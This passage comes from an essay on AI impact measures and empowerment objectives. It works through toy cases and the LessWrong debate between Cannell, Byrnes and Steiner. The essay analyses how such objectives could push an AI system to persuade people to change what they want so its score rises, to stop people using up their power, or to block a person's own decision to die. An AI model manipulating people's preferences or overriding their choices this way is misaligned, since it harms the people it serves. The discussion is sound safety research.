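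Lindner and colleagues make a similar point with a chemical plant. An AI system is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of its waste. One reaction produces a small amount of mostly toxic waste, and another produces more waste that is harmless, such as oxygen, so the system has a reason to choose the toxic reaction. Changing the weight of the penalty doesn't help, because the system shuts the plant if the weight is high and can still choose the toxic reaction if it is lower. Penalizing lost options would work better than penalizing mass if the toxic waste killed the fish people catch in a river, but only if the measure counted those people's options.

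One reply to this criticism comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which argues that the environment is already fairly good by human standards, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. If that is right, penalising large changes makes sense even without knowing which ones are bad. The reply supports some general caution, but it doesn't help an agent choose between two changes of the same size. It is also weakest where people most want change, for instance after an earthquake.

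Irreplaceable things cause a different problem. A robot clearing a desk might throw away the only letters a woman has from her father. If the model treats all old paper alike, any other bundle can replace them and the loss is zero. If the letters have their own state among 100, the loss under uniform random rewards is 0.0001. She would mind losing them even if she was never going to read them again. A prior could give the letters enough weight, but somebody would have to know which papers mattered to her.

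No prior can represent a wish to have fewer options. Adding an option can't lower the value Kreps's formula gives a menu, whatever the person's tastes, because the best item on a longer menu is at least as good as the best item on any shorter menu it contains. Yet people hand over their car keys before a party, and most would rather not own a button that could destroy the city if pressed by mistake. Foster notes in a footnote that his approach assumes added options have positive value and don't make deciding too hard. Designers can relax this assumption by modelling a person who makes mistakes, as Heitzig and Potham do.

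### Changing what people want

Foster describes Jill, a graduate who would like to be a civil engineer but becomes a teacher. In one version, society has closed engineering to her. In another, her village pressures her into adopting a local chieftain's preferences. A measure of lost options registers the first case but not the second, because the same jobs are still open to her. Turner's thesis opens with a possible future in which thousands of machine-learning systems compete for people's attention, as Facebook does now, and nobody can get rid of them. Such systems could change what people want while leaving them able, in principle, to do almost everything they could do before.

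Learning people's goals can make this worse. Suppose 70% of a town's residents want a garden, which they have a 20% chance of getting, and the other 30% want to watch films, which they can do whenever they like. An assistant scores its work by the average chance that people get what they want.

| Assistant's action | Average with the original weights | Average with updated weights |
|---|---|---|
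| Nothing | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Creates allotments, so the chance of a garden rises to 60% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Persuades people until only 10% want a garden | 0.44 | 0.92 |

If the assistant keeps updating its weights to match what people currently want, its best plan is to persuade them to want something else. Fixing the weights in advance removes that incentive but doesn't penalize persuasion, so the assistant still has no reason to avoid it when it helps with the main task. Fixed weights also don't adjust when people change their minds for good reasons. Using random goals is one way to fix the weights, which gives them an advantage over goals learned from people's behaviour.

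Measures of influence may conflict more directly with openness to change. SensorimotorAI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026) summarises a result by the computer scientist David Abel. He treats plasticity, an agent's openness to being changed by experience, as the mirror image of empowerment, and proves that no agent can maximise both. An assistant that maximised a person's empowerment would therefore leave her less open to learning from the world than she could be.

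### Is empowerment almost enough?

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), an essay by Jacob Cannell on the forum LessWrong, argues that more knowledge, wealth, health and influence make almost any long-term goal easier to achieve. A safe AI system could therefore simply increase people's power, without a detailed model of their values. In the comments, Cannell connects this to random goals. He argues that people's values drift and errors in predicting them compound, so a realistic forecast of what people will want in the distant future covers a huge range of goals. He says maximising empowerment is equivalent to doing well on average across that range, at least for a wide class of values.

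One of his critics, Charlie Steiner, compared the result to rivers that all run into the same ocean. An AI system whose goal is to make people powerful is indifferent to what they want the power for, and it has a reason to stop them from using it up. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, developed the objection in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022). He distinguishes the things people want for their own sake, such as friendship, beauty and fun, from the power that helps them get these things. The system would have a reason to stop people from even wanting to use up their power on these things. For example, it might replace trust between friends with a system of contracts that coordinates people better, and remove the feelings that the contracts had made unnecessary.

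POWER illustrates the first half of this objection. Because it averages over all goals, it doesn't distinguish making a choice from losing the ability to choose. A woman who can move to any of 100 places has a POWER of 0.99. If she settles for good in the one she loves, her POWER falls to 0.5, the same as if someone had locked her up in a place chosen at random.

Cannell replied that empowerment stands in only for people's long-term interests, which is why the title says "almost". For the short term, he said, the system should use a learned model of human values, along with a learned rate for trading the two off. He also proposed a deadline. A system built to maximise people's power in 2048 would have no incentive to influence how they spend that power in 2049. Byrnes agreed that this would avoid the problem he had raised. As for rewriting people's desires, Cannell thought a superhuman system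 could empower people more effectively by creating wealth itself than by turning them into better earners. It would also have to keep them recognisably the same people, or it would no longer be empowering them. Steiner replied that the system would treat this as a constraint and would still erase every difference that the test for identity allowed.

The deadline is the strongest of these answers, because it gives people a date after which they can use what they have gained. But the full proposal now includes learned values, a learned discount rate and a definition of personal identity, and errors in any of them could be serious. The convergence Cannell relies on is also less general than he suggests. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most goals, because a few goals with very high returns can raise the average even though most goals would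 do better elsewhere.

Other commenters looked for cases where power and welfare are completely unrelated. One imagined a person in front of a box that encrypts her actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Her empowerment would be enormous, but she would have no idea how to bring about anything she wanted. Average attainable utility has the same problem if it assumes perfect play, since a perfect player could break the code. A measure based on what she would actually achieve would avoid this problem. Byrnes doubted that an AI system would learn a reliable concept of empowerment by itself, and asked how anyone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle.

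The commenter JenniferRM asked what such a system would do if someone decided, after centuries of life, that she wanted to die. Cannell accepted that the system would try to prevent this, and argued that any well-aligned system would too, because the wish usually comes from suffering that could be relieved. Another reader pointed out that several countries allow euthanasia. The disagreement is about ethics, but it also concerns the measure, because a system using it would oppose the person's decision however the ethical question is answered.

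These objections apply less to preserving options than to maximising them, because an agent with an inaction baseline gains nothing by stopping the woman from settling down. But it still has a reason not to *help* her, because a robot that carries her furniture to the home she will never leave contributes to the same fall from 0.99 to 0.5.

### Learning the weights from people

One alternative is to find out which goals people have and weight them accordingly. Lindner and colleagues review several ways to do this. Zhang, Durfee and Singh let a system ask a person which features of the environment it may change, choosing the most informative questions. Shah and colleagues infer preferences from how people have already arranged the world. An intact vase in the middle of a busy room, for example, suggests that somebody has been walking around it. Lindner and colleagues also suggest that the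 agent could treat a large impact penalty as a signal to stop and ask, instead of ruling the action out.

Learned weights deal with Sen's objection and with the 30% case, but they protect new wants poorly. Suppose designers give 90% of the weight to goals learned from 1,000 past requests and spread the other 10% evenly over 100 states. A state that people asked for in 30% of the requests then has a weight of 0.271. A state that nobody has asked for has a weight of 0.001, a tenth of what it had when all states counted equally. But its absence from 1,000 requests is consistent with people wanting it up to about 0.3% of the time, and past requests can't show whether people will come to want it later.

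Inferring goals also brings back the risk of inferring them wrongly, which *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* set out to avoid. Asking people before high-impact actions is a compromise, because a badly chosen weight then often leads to an unnecessary question instead of damage. But this only works if the agent's measure of impact rates the action as high-impact. If the agent uses uniform random rewards, throwing away the letters scores 0.0001, so it will throw them away without asking.
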